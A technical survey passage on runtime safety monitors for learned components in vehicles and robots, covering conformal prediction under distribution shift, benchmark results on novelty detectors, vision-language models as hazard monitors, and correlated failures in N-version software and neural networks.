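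A partial remedy is to weight each pixel's reconstruction error by its influence on the monitored network's output, as Cai and Koutsoukos do in their 2022 version. A badly reconstructed road sign then counts for less if the distance estimate does not depend on it. With the settings above, this weighting raised the monitor's average delay from 18.65 images to 23.36, partly because the monitor does not react to rain that has not yet affected the estimate.

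### A learned fault diagnoser on an underwater vehicle

The clearest example of one learned component checking another comes from *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021), which uses a simulated underwater vehicle modelled on the commercial BlueROV2 robot. The vehicle has four thrusters for horizontal motion and two for vertical motion. A thruster can lose power when weed wraps round it or a blade breaks. Classical fault-tolerant control would look for this with residuals, but this system uses a neural network. Once a second, the network takes in the six thruster commands, the six measured rotation speeds and the commanded change of heading. It then picks one of 22 diagnoses: "nominal", one covering the vertical thrusters, and twenty that each name a horizontal thruster and its approximate loss of power.

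The monitor is a second network with almost the same architecture, trained on the same data. It maps readings with the same diagnosis close together and readings with different diagnoses far apart. To score a candidate diagnosis, the monitor divides the distance from the current reading to the centre of that diagnosis's group by the distance to the nearest other centre. Comparison with calibration scores then gives a p-value for each of the 22 diagnoses, and two summary numbers follow:

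- Credibility is the p-value of the diagnosis that the first network chose.
- Confidence is one minus the highest p-value among the other diagnoses.

The system accepts a diagnosis if a weighted sum of its credibility and confidence exceeds a threshold. The search for the best weights gave 0.9 for credibility and −0.3 for confidence, with a threshold of −0.1, so higher confidence unexpectedly lowers the score. At a confidence of 0.95, a diagnosis with credibility 0.6 scores 0.255 and is accepted, while one with credibility 0.05 scores −0.24 and is rejected.

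Accepted diagnoses go to a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and tasks that programmers write by hand and the vehicle's computer evaluates at regular intervals. If a horizontal thruster still has between 50 and 90 percent of its power, the tree reduces the paired thruster's power to match, so that the vehicle does not veer. Below 50 percent, it switches off both. A fault in a vertical thruster triggers a warning, and if the warning persists, the vehicle surfaces. If the monitor rejects a diagnosis, the system continues as if there were no fault. The monitor can therefore stop the vehicle from responding to a false diagnosis, but it cannot trigger a response when the diagnoser misses a fault.

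Stojcsics and colleagues ran more than 400 simulations. They used 349 of them to gather data, and then tested the finished system in 60 scenarios, three for each of the twenty horizontal faults, with sharper turns than in training. They report that the diagnoser alone had a recall of 84.05 percent, against 98.37 percent with the monitor. The two figures do not measure the same thing. The published numbers fit together only if the second is the share of correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted. On that reading, 10,000 diagnoses divide as follows:

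| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis | 8,268 | 137 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 478 | 1,117 |

The monitor caught 70 percent of the wrong diagnoses and discarded very few correct ones. The error rate among the diagnoses that the vehicle acted on fell from 16 percent to 5.5 percent. This improvement is useful but still far short of the reliability that a safety case for an aircraft or a car would need.

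The vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions without diagnosis and reallocation of thrust, and 6 with the whole system running. All six involved a rear thruster with only 41 percent of its power. The system identified the fault within about two seconds in those runs, but the vehicle still could not complete the course in time. The monitor's contribution to the improvement is unknown, because no set of missions used the diagnoser without the monitor.

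The conformal guarantee is also weak here. Stojcsics and colleagues shuffled readings taken one second apart before splitting them, so the calibration set contains near-copies of the training data. They also used the calibration set to validate both networks during training, although calibration data should not influence the networks. And the test readings were not exchangeable with the calibration data, because the test missions had sharper turns.

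The same vehicle has another monitor, which checks whether the sonar images reaching a pipe-tracking network resemble its training data. As the images differ more from that data, the behaviour tree first slows the vehicle to its minimum speed and then stops using the network's estimate of where the pipe is. This graded response makes false alarms less harmful, because the first reaction causes only a short delay.

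### Monitors trained on degraded data

Engineers who care more about wrong answers than unfamiliar inputs can train a monitor to predict wrong answers directly. This requires many examples of the monitored component failing, which are scarce in ordinary data. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) create these examples by damaging good images until the component fails.

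Their component reads speed-limit signs and is 98 percent accurate on clean images. They started from 4,110 photographs of German signs and simulated two effects of bad weather and dirty lenses. Haze blends each pixel x with a fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only fog remains. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Applying all 25 combinations of five fog levels and five blur levels to every photograph gives 102,750 images.

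Vardal and colleagues then measured the sign reader's accuracy under each combination and used it to label every image in that combination. At 70 percent or above the car may drive normally, between 40 and 70 percent it must slow down, and below 40 percent it must stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen combinations fell into the top group, seven into the middle and three into the bottom. A new network learned to predict the label from the image alone and was right for 92 percent of test images, compared with 60 percent for always answering "drive normally".

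The label depends on the weather conditions in an image and does not record whether the sign reader read that sign correctly. In a combination where the sign reader is 75 percent accurate, the quarter of images it misreads are still labelled "drive normally". The monitor can therefore detect bad conditions, but not an individual error such as reading a 30 as an 80. The 92 percent figure also comes from tests on kinds of image damage the monitor had seen in training. Each photograph appears in 25 versions, split randomly between training and testing, so the monitor had usually seen the same sign under other levels of the same two effects.

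Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real conditions involve more factors and rarely affect an image evenly. Covering every combination of five factors at five levels each would turn the 4,110 photographs into 12.8 million images. Even that training set would not prepare the monitor for an overturned trailer in clear weather, because the image would be neither hazy nor blurred.

### Conformal methods when the distribution shifts

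Since 2025, much of the work on conformal methods for vehicles and robots has addressed their main weakness, which is that their guarantees depend on new data resembling the calibration data. This weakness matters because a monitor is needed mostly when new data differ from the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that once the distribution shifts, "these guarantees collapse".

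Robust conformal prediction widens the safety margins enough to cover any shift up to a stated size. Rahaman and colleagues combine it with a diffusion model, a network that generates synthetic data, and use the wider margins to allow for differences between the synthetic data and reality. They tested this combination in simulation. But someone has to bound the shift in advance. In tests with missing laser beams, noisy readings and extra traffic, Lin and colleagues measured shifts that all exceeded what the robust method could cover.

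Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which needs no such bound because it learns from its mistakes during operation. Their monitor does not ask whether an input is unfamiliar. A learned predictor forecasts the vehicle's next five steps, and from these the monitor calculates the smallest safety margin, meaning the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the vehicle must keep. It raises an alarm if the forecast margin is smaller than an allowance for error. The allowance is large enough to cover a share 1 − δₜ of recent forecast errors, and δₜ changes after every outcome:

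δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers δₜ, which makes the next allowance larger and an alarm more likely. Over a long run, the error rate approaches δ however the data change.

This guarantee covers only the average error rate. Over T steps, the rate can exceed its target by up to (δ₁ + γ)/(Tγ), where δ₁ is the starting value. With the published settings, δ = δ₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this limit is 21/T. In a run of 200 steps, the longest in one of the two tests, errors could therefore occur 20.5 percent of the time instead of 10. Each error lowers δₜ by only 0.0045, so starting from 0.1, the formula permits 23 errors in a row before δₜ falls below zero, which makes the allowance unlimited and forces an alarm. If the example car applied the method to its ten images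 a second, those 23 errors would take 2.3 seconds, but the car has only 1.4 seconds before it must brake. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) also warns that a series of severe violations can push the system off course faster than the method adapts.

Adaptation did not always help in practice either. When a simulated car lost five of its 21 laser beams, the adaptive method warned of 56 percent of violations, no more than ordinary conformal prediction. The figure rose to 94 percent only after Lin and colleagues also retrained the predictor on data from the new conditions.

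Acting on a monitor's output can itself cause a distribution shift. A car that slows down after an alarm sees different images from one that keeps its speed, and the monitor's calibration data may come from cars that never slowed. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in groups of interacting machines. Changing the safety margins changes how the machines behave, which can alter the distribution of future scores and invalidate the guarantee, so the method has to allow for the shift its own updates cause.

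Lin and colleagues also assume that their monitor knows the positions of the vehicle and all obstacles without error, which lets them study monitoring separately from perception. In the example car, those positions would come from the obstacle detector. If the detector misses the trailer, the forecast margin is large, and so is the margin calculated from the detector's output five steps later. The two agree, so eₜ stays at 0 and the allowance shrinks as the car approaches the trailer.

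## How often are learned monitors wrong?

A monitor's false-alarm rate and miss rate mean little separately, because a monitor can avoid every false alarm by never raising an alarm and avoid every miss by always raising one. A single score that combines the two rates can make a useless monitor look good. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 sets of images and published both rates in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They concluded that the monitors were no better than random guessing.

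### Three monitors and 79 datasets

The monitored component was LeNet, a small image classifier with about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Ferreira and colleagues trained one copy on German traffic signs and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten everyday things such as dogs and cars. Each monitor works on a different part of the network:

- ALOOC works on the input. It tries to rebuild each image as a member of a known class and raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the original.
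- Outside-the-Box works on the network's internal values. It stores the range of values that training images produce and raises an alarm when a new image falls outside that range.
- ODIN works on the output. It rescales the network's confidence and raises an alarm when the result falls below a threshold.

Each test set mixed ordinary images with one kind of unfamiliar image. Some of these showed classes absent from training, such as Belgian road signs. Others were familiar images with added noise, simulated sensor failures, different weather or an adversarial attack. The summary score was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

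MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count correct alarms and correct silences, FP counts false alarms, and FN counts missed detections. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. With German signs as the familiar images, the results for new classes were as follows:

| Monitor | Unfamiliar images | False alarms | Missed detections | MCC |
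| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALOOC | Belgian signs | 50% | 49% | 0.01 |
| Outside-the-Box | Belgian signs | 61% | 11% | 0.23 |
| ODIN | Belgian signs | 99% | 0% | 0.03 |
| ALOOC | Everyday photographs | 56% | 37% | 0.05 |
| Outside-the-Box | Everyday photographs | 79% | 9% | 0.15 |
| ODIN | Everyday photographs | 100% | 2% | 0.07 |

ODIN's published rates are odd, given that Ferreira and colleagues set its threshold at the lowest confidence it gave any training image, which should make it reject very few familiar signs. The rates may be inverted, but either way ODIN treated nearly every image alike.

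The kind of change affected the scores as much as the choice of monitor did. On German signs, ALOOC scored 0.81 in simulated heavy snow and −0.28 in dense fog. Across all the datasets, there was no statistically significant difference between the three monitors.

Letting a monitor cancel the sign classifier's answers also lowered its score on familiar images, from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, because many of the cancelled answers were right. ALOOC took 0.22 seconds per image on a laptop processor, which is too slow for the example car's ten images a second.

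Ferreira and colleagues tuned every monitor on familiar images only. This is realistic, because nobody has samples of unforeseen inputs, but it is harsher than the usual practice. ODIN's developers had calibrated it with unfamiliar images, and the rain monitor that caught all 92 rainy runs in the previous section was tuned partly on examples of heavy rain. The benchmark also used one small network and still images in random order, with no vehicle reacting to the alarms. It is good evidence that these monitors do not work off the shelf, but weak evidence about monitors built for one machine and one known danger.

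### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Most of these scores measure how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target, because the purpose of a monitor is to catch wrong outputs. A novelty detector that works perfectly gives the right response in only two of four cases:

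| | The component is right | The component is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar input** | Correct silence: an ordinary car, detected | Missed detection: an ordinary pedestrian, overlooked |
| **Unfamiliar input** | False alarm: an overexposed photograph of a dog, still classified as a dog | Correct alarm: an overturned trailer, read as clear road |

They propose judging monitors by the network's scope instead, which is the set of inputs x for which the network's output f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x). An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for no other.

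A practical advantage of the scope is that anyone with labelled test images can check it, whereas nobody can say exactly where a training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, one network's accuracy had dropped by about 13 percent at the second step but was still above 80 percent. People can disagree about whether those photographs count as unfamiliar, but they can use the labels to check which ones the network got wrong.

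To measure the difference between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting a network's errors, one study simulated a flawless novelty detector by giving it the correct label, familiar or unfamiliar, for every test image. The study then counted how many of the network's errors the detector caught in 54 scenarios, made from 27 datasets and two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors in most scenarios. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

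The share of errors that a flawless novelty detector catches depends heavily on how many test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a network misreads 5 percent of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, the novelty detector catches 1,000 of 1,050 errors, or 95 percent. If only 20 of the 2,000 images are unfamiliar, it catches 20 of 119 errors, or 17 percent. On an ordinary road, most of the network's errors could therefore be on familiar images, which a novelty detector is designed to ignore. However, misreading one unfamiliar object, such as an overturned trailer, may matter more than misreading a hundred signs.

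Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on what they were meant to detect. Outside-the-Box detected the largest share of the network's errors but was not the best at recognising unfamiliar images. On average, a simple version of it missed 25 percent of the errors, and 32 percent of its alarms were false. Fitting it only to training images that the network classifies correctly reduced missed errors to 23 percent and left the share of false alarms almost unchanged.

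Some researchers still treat success at detecting novel inputs as a measure of safety, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. It cites a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling would be unfamiliar to the robot but has no bearing on whether it will hit a wall.

### Predicting danger to the whole system

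Not all wrong outputs are dangerous. A car may behave no differently if it mistakes a tree for a street lamp, but missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). Some monitors therefore learn to predict when the whole machine will fail.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built a learned monitor for a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. Leaving the runway counts as a failure.

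Examples of failure came from reachability analysis, a way of calculating which starting states lead to a given outcome. Let l be the aircraft's distance from the edge of the runway, counted as negative once it has left. The value of a starting state x is the smallest distance that the aircraft reaches in the next eight seconds:

V(x) = min l(x_τ), for 0 ≤ τ ≤ 8 s

Here x_τ is the state after τ seconds of steering by TaxiNet. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway. To compute V, Gupta and colleagues rendered the camera image at each point on a grid of about a million positions and headings, ran TaxiNet on every image, and used its steering commands to solve for the motion numerically.

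They did this for twelve combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, drawing 20,000 random states from each. They used V to label the image at each state as dangerous or safe, which gave 240,000 examples without hand labelling. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the image alone.

The tests took place at a time of day absent from the training data, on the three training runways and two new ones. The monitor missed between 2.6 and 9.7 percent of dangerous images. Gupta and colleagues report overall accuracy, from 89.7 to 98.2 percent, instead of a false-alarm rate. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of dangerous images caught and the share of safe images passed, so it limits what the false-alarm rate could be. In one set of conditions at San Francisco, the monitor caught 90.3 percent of dangerous images but its accuracy was 89.7 percent, so it must have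 raised false alarms on more than 10 percent of safe images.

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues labelled the same states in two more conventional ways. One method marks an image as dangerous when TaxiNet's estimate is far off. It marked some states from which the aircraft stayed on the runway, and did not mark others in which a small error led the aircraft off the runway. The other method trains five copies of TaxiNet and marks an image when their estimates disagree. In some states, all five agreed on a wrong estimate. The comparisons do not include miss and false-alarm rates for monitors trained on these labels, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

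Slowing the aircraft at each alarm made it only modestly safer. On one runway, 25.75 percent of starting states led to failure under TaxiNet alone and 18.24 percent with the slowing, so about seven in ten failures remained. Missed detections cannot explain all of these, since the monitor missed less than 9 percent of dangerous images on that runway. The response was also weak, as each alarm cut the speed by only 0.01 m/s. Even if every image raised an alarm, at 25 images a second the aircraft would need 20 seconds to stop.

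Many of the monitor's errors occurred near the boundary V = 0, where almost identical images can have opposite labels. It also did poorly on a runway whose yellow lines caused TaxiNet to make errors, because no training runway had yellow lines. The monitor had learned to recognize failures only under conditions like those in its training data, a limitation it shares with other learned components.

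Lin and colleagues avoid images altogether. Their monitor, described in the previous section, forecasts the distance to the nearest obstacle and raises an alarm when the predicted margin is too small. They trained the forecaster on simulated runs under normal conditions. One set of runs came from a small racing car in a square of corridors, and the other from a car on a track with one other vehicle. They then removed laser beams or added traffic, and compared five versions of the monitor:

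| Version | Violations missed, five of 21 beams lost | Share of alarms that were false | Violations missed, up to five other cars | Share of alarms that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast taken at face value | 52% | 0% | 18% | 29% |
| Ordinary conformal allowance | 44% | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| Robust conformal allowance | 55% | 13% | 23% | 29% |
| Adaptive conformal allowance | 44% | 8% | 3% | 46% |
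| Adaptive allowance and retraining | 6% | 24% | 2% | 41% |

With the lost beams, retraining removed most of the misses but tripled the share of false alarms. It also made alarms come earlier, an average of 4.75 steps before a violation (out of a possible five), compared with 3.11 for the adaptive allowance alone. On the track, almost all the improvement came from the adaptive allowance, which also produced many more false alarms.

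The best row describes a monitor that has already retrained on its large forecasting errors in the new conditions. The monitor in the first car to lose five beams would not yet have done so, and would have the 44 percent miss rate. None of these figures includes the effect of perception errors.

### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model is a large network that is trained on images and text from many sources and can answer questions about a picture. Its training data are far broader than the data used to train a car's obstacle detector, so it might recognise an overturned trailer that the detector misses.

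In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language models in the driving simulator CARLA. They drew the car's planned path on the camera image and asked each model whether the path was safe. A path counted as dangerous if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The test contained 2,489 images with dangerous paths and 12,832 with safe ones.

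| Model | Dangerous paths missed | False alarms on safe paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct answer | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, direct answer | 60.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated | 10.4% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, calibrated | 11.6% | 44.5% |

To calibrate the model, Marques and colleagues replaced its answer with a score from a small classifier trained on its internal values. They set a threshold for the score using examples of collisions, aiming to miss at most 10 percent, and gave more weight to examples that resembled the current scene. Without that weighting, Qwen missed 22.5 percent of dangerous paths and raised false alarms on 27.7 percent of safe ones, so the weighting largely exchanged one kind of error for the other.

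Even the calibrated results may understate how often the monitors are wrong. The test scenarios were new, but they belonged to the same three families as the calibration scenarios: hard braking, pedestrians on the road, and walls. All the data came from 90 simulated drives, so the thousands of test images are far from independent. Both models are fairly small, at about eight billion parameters each, and a larger one might do better if it could answer in time.

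For robot arms, a further obstacle is the shortage of recorded failures. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created failures from successful recordings. In simulation, they altered the arm's movements, for example by leaving the gripper open. With real recordings, they mostly kept the images and changed the instruction so that the recorded action no longer matched it. They trained a vision-language model to check each step of a task, using about 31,000 examples balanced between successes and failures.

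On three sets of real recordings, the model judged completed steps with 86, 77 and 85 percent accuracy. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without this training, scored 80, 77 and 79 percent. These figures do not separate missed failures from false alarms. Because the model compares images from before and after a step, it can judge the step only after it ends. That is useful for a robot arm that can retry a failed grasp, but too late for a car that needs a warning before a collision.

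Simpler models that score how well an image matches a phrase can also screen for hazards. According to *Vision and Language* (2026), prompts that name categories of hazard cause fewer false alarms than one broad prompt for "hazard", and they work best when the hazard changes the whole scene, as poor visibility does. A trailer lying across one lane changes much less of the image. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a monitor for robots controlled directly by a vision-language network, and recommends using it alongside other safeguards because it still produces false alarms and missed detections.

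### From test results to safety claims

The worked example in the section on the regress assumed a monitor that overlooks 1 in 100 of the hazards the detector misses. The best monitors above miss between 2 and 10 percent of dangerous cases, and only after retraining or in conditions close to their training data. At 10 percent, the share of hazards that get past both components is 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, so the monitor reduces missed hazards by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. This calculation assumes that the monitor does as well on hazards the detector misses as on hazards in general, and none of these miss rates shows that it does.

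False alarms cause more trouble on the road than in a test, because danger is rarer there. If a share π of images is dangerous, and the monitor has miss rate m and false-alarm rate a, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a]

In the CARLA test, 16 percent of images were dangerous, yet about three in four of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were false. On a road where one image in a thousand is dangerous, only one alarm in 112 would be genuine for a monitor with m = a = 10 percent, roughly the San Francisco result. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the miss rate in the safety claim no longer applies. A safety claim needs the miss and false-alarm rates at the same threshold, and an estimate of how often danger occurs.

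A more basic objection is that the novelties in benchmarks may not resemble real ones. Researchers often create benchmark novelties by combining two photograph collections with different classes, or by adding artificial fog and noise. For driving, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a test set of 66 real scenes, each with one hazard painted into the image. New classes and added fog or noise don't cover a hazard like an overturned truck, which the 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues puts in a separate category for known objects in unusual relations to their surroundings. A monitor that can separate road signs from photographs of frogs can still miss such a hazard.

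*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* warns that a monitor's scores depend strongly on which novel inputs are used to test it. It also describes a problem specific to large pretrained models, whose training data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar images. A good score could then come from familiarity with the benchmark and would be weak evidence that the monitor can detect inputs that are actually new.

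Artificial tests are still worth running because engineers can stage the same crash thousands of times, with and without the monitor. But the results are more useful for rejecting a monitor than for approving one. A monitor that fails in simulated fog is unfit for a car that will be driven in fog, while a pass is evidence only about the kind of fog and the threshold tested. To estimate a failure rate per hour of driving, the carmaker would also have to know how often each kind of hazard occurs, including the kinds that nobody thought to simulate.

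## Do two components fail together, and does retraining change that?

In the earlier example, we assumed that a shared cause defeats both the detector and its monitor in 10 percent of the detector's misses. In the 1980s, engineers measured how often ordinary programs written by separate teams fail together, and their findings also apply to neural networks.

### Voting and diverse design

Hardware engineers guard against broken parts by installing more than one. In a common arrangement, three computers calculate the same output and a voter passes on the majority result. If each computer fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

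3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001, this is about three in a million. The arrangement works well against wear because three processors rarely burn out at the same time.

Running three copies of a program and voting on their outputs does not help against design faults. All three copies contain the same faults, so the same input produces the same wrong output three times and the voter passes it on. Likewise, three copies of the obstacle detector all miss the same overturned trailer.

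Small differences in input or internal state can keep two copies of the same software from failing together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and survived 82 percent of the failures it caused. Many software failures depend on a momentary state of the machine, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Small differences help less when two cameras mounted side by side view a trailer lying across the road, because it looks much the same from both positions.

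The usual defence against design faults is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and a voter compares their outputs. Two versions cannot form a majority, but a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described two such systems already in use. The Airbus A310's wing flap and slat system ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed for too long. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems responded safely to a disagreement, but neither could detect an error that the two programs shared.

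Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the company did not want to restrict communication between software and system engineers, because that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs that students wrote from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program implemented a simple anti-missile system that reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size.

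Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were good. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

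The habits of one computer science department cannot explain these joint failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two versions failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited precision that the task required. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to people working alone finding the same things difficult, not to the specification.

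The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

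Knight and Leveson also examined every possible group of three programs. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority voting still made these groups ten times as reliable, on average, as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied an improvement of more than 600 times. The groups also varied widely, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

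### Why separate development does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why such programs fail together. They considered all the programs that developers might write for one specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program picked at random from these fails on input x. θ(x) is close to zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

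The chance that one random version fails on a random input is E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use.

Now take two versions whose developers had no contact. For a given input x, the failure of one says nothing about the failure of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It cannot be negative, so E[θ²] is at least E[θ]², the value expected under independence. The two are equal only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult.

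Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1 percent of inputs and zero on the rest:

- One version fails with probability E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³.
- Independence predicts that two versions fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.
- They actually fail together with probability E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴.

The two versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1 percent, and on those inputs the second version fails one time in ten, compared with one time in a thousand across all inputs. Separating the teams further cannot reduce the rate of joint failure, because the calculation already assumes they had no contact.

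Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, and no input causes more than a tenth of all versions to fail. A majority vote would need five versions to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if failures were independent, but it needs seventeen because some inputs are more likely than others to cause failures.

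Majority voting can increase the probability of failure on inputs where more than half of all versions fail. If θ(x) = 0.6, a single version fails on x with probability 0.6, but a majority of three fails with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of versions grows. An overturned trailer could well be such an input for obstacle detectors trained on ordinary traffic. A car with three detectors would then do better to brake when any one of them reports an obstacle, since all three miss it with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. However, the car would also brake whenever any one of them raised a false alarm.

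### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when managers force the processes to differ, for example by requiring different programming languages or test methods. Each process then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

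P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for process A tend to be easy for process B. The pair then fails together less often than it would if the two failed independently.

In the worked example, suppose each process has its own set of hard inputs, making up 1 percent of all inputs. If the two sets do not overlap, the versions never fail together. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together with probability 0.005 × 0.1² = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is fifty times the probability under independence. The overlap would have to shrink to a hundredth of the hard inputs for the pair to do as well as independence predicts.

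Littlewood and colleagues see no way, at present, to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson programs and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted faults, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. A second version that fails on quite different inputs may still be a poor choice if it fails too often.

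Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the argument beyond software, to any components whose chance of failure varies with their surroundings. For example, thick fog makes both a camera and a laser scanner more likely to miss an obstacle, so their failures can be correlated even though they work on different physical principles.

### Errors that neural networks share

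For a learned component, training takes the place of the programming team, and θ(x) is the chance that a network produced by a given training procedure fails on x. Retraining the obstacle detector from a different random starting point changes its weights but not the gaps in its training data. Most of the networks may handle ordinary cars well but miss the trailer, which gives θ a large variance across inputs.

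Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ(x) for a program would take many independently written versions, which no real project can afford. Training twenty small networks is far cheaper than hiring twenty teams of programmers, so engineers can estimate θ(x) for a network, but only on inputs they already have.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors among seven detection networks in the driving simulator CARLA. For each image, they listed every object that was present or that any network reported, then calculated the share that all the networks in a group got wrong. Two networks from the YOLO family were both wrong on 14.5 percent of the objects, and at least one was wrong on 23.2 percent. Their average individual error rate was therefore (14.5 + 23.2) / 2, or about 19 percent. If their errors were independent,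 both would have been wrong on at most 3.6 percent of the objects. FCOS and SSD, whose designs are less similar, had nearly the same average error rate but were both wrong on only 7.1 percent.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector on the same recorded street scenes, with 187,544 labelled objects, and noted which detector found each object. The camera detector missed 53.6 percent of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8 percent. If the misses were independent, 21.3 percent of the objects would have been missed by both, but 31.2 percent were.

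| Pair | Individual error rates | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong as measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, same image | About 19% on average | At most 3.6% | 14.5% |
| FCOS and SSD, same image | About 20% on average | At most 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Camera and lidar, all distances | 53.6% and 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Camera and lidar, within 10 metres | 18.7% and 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

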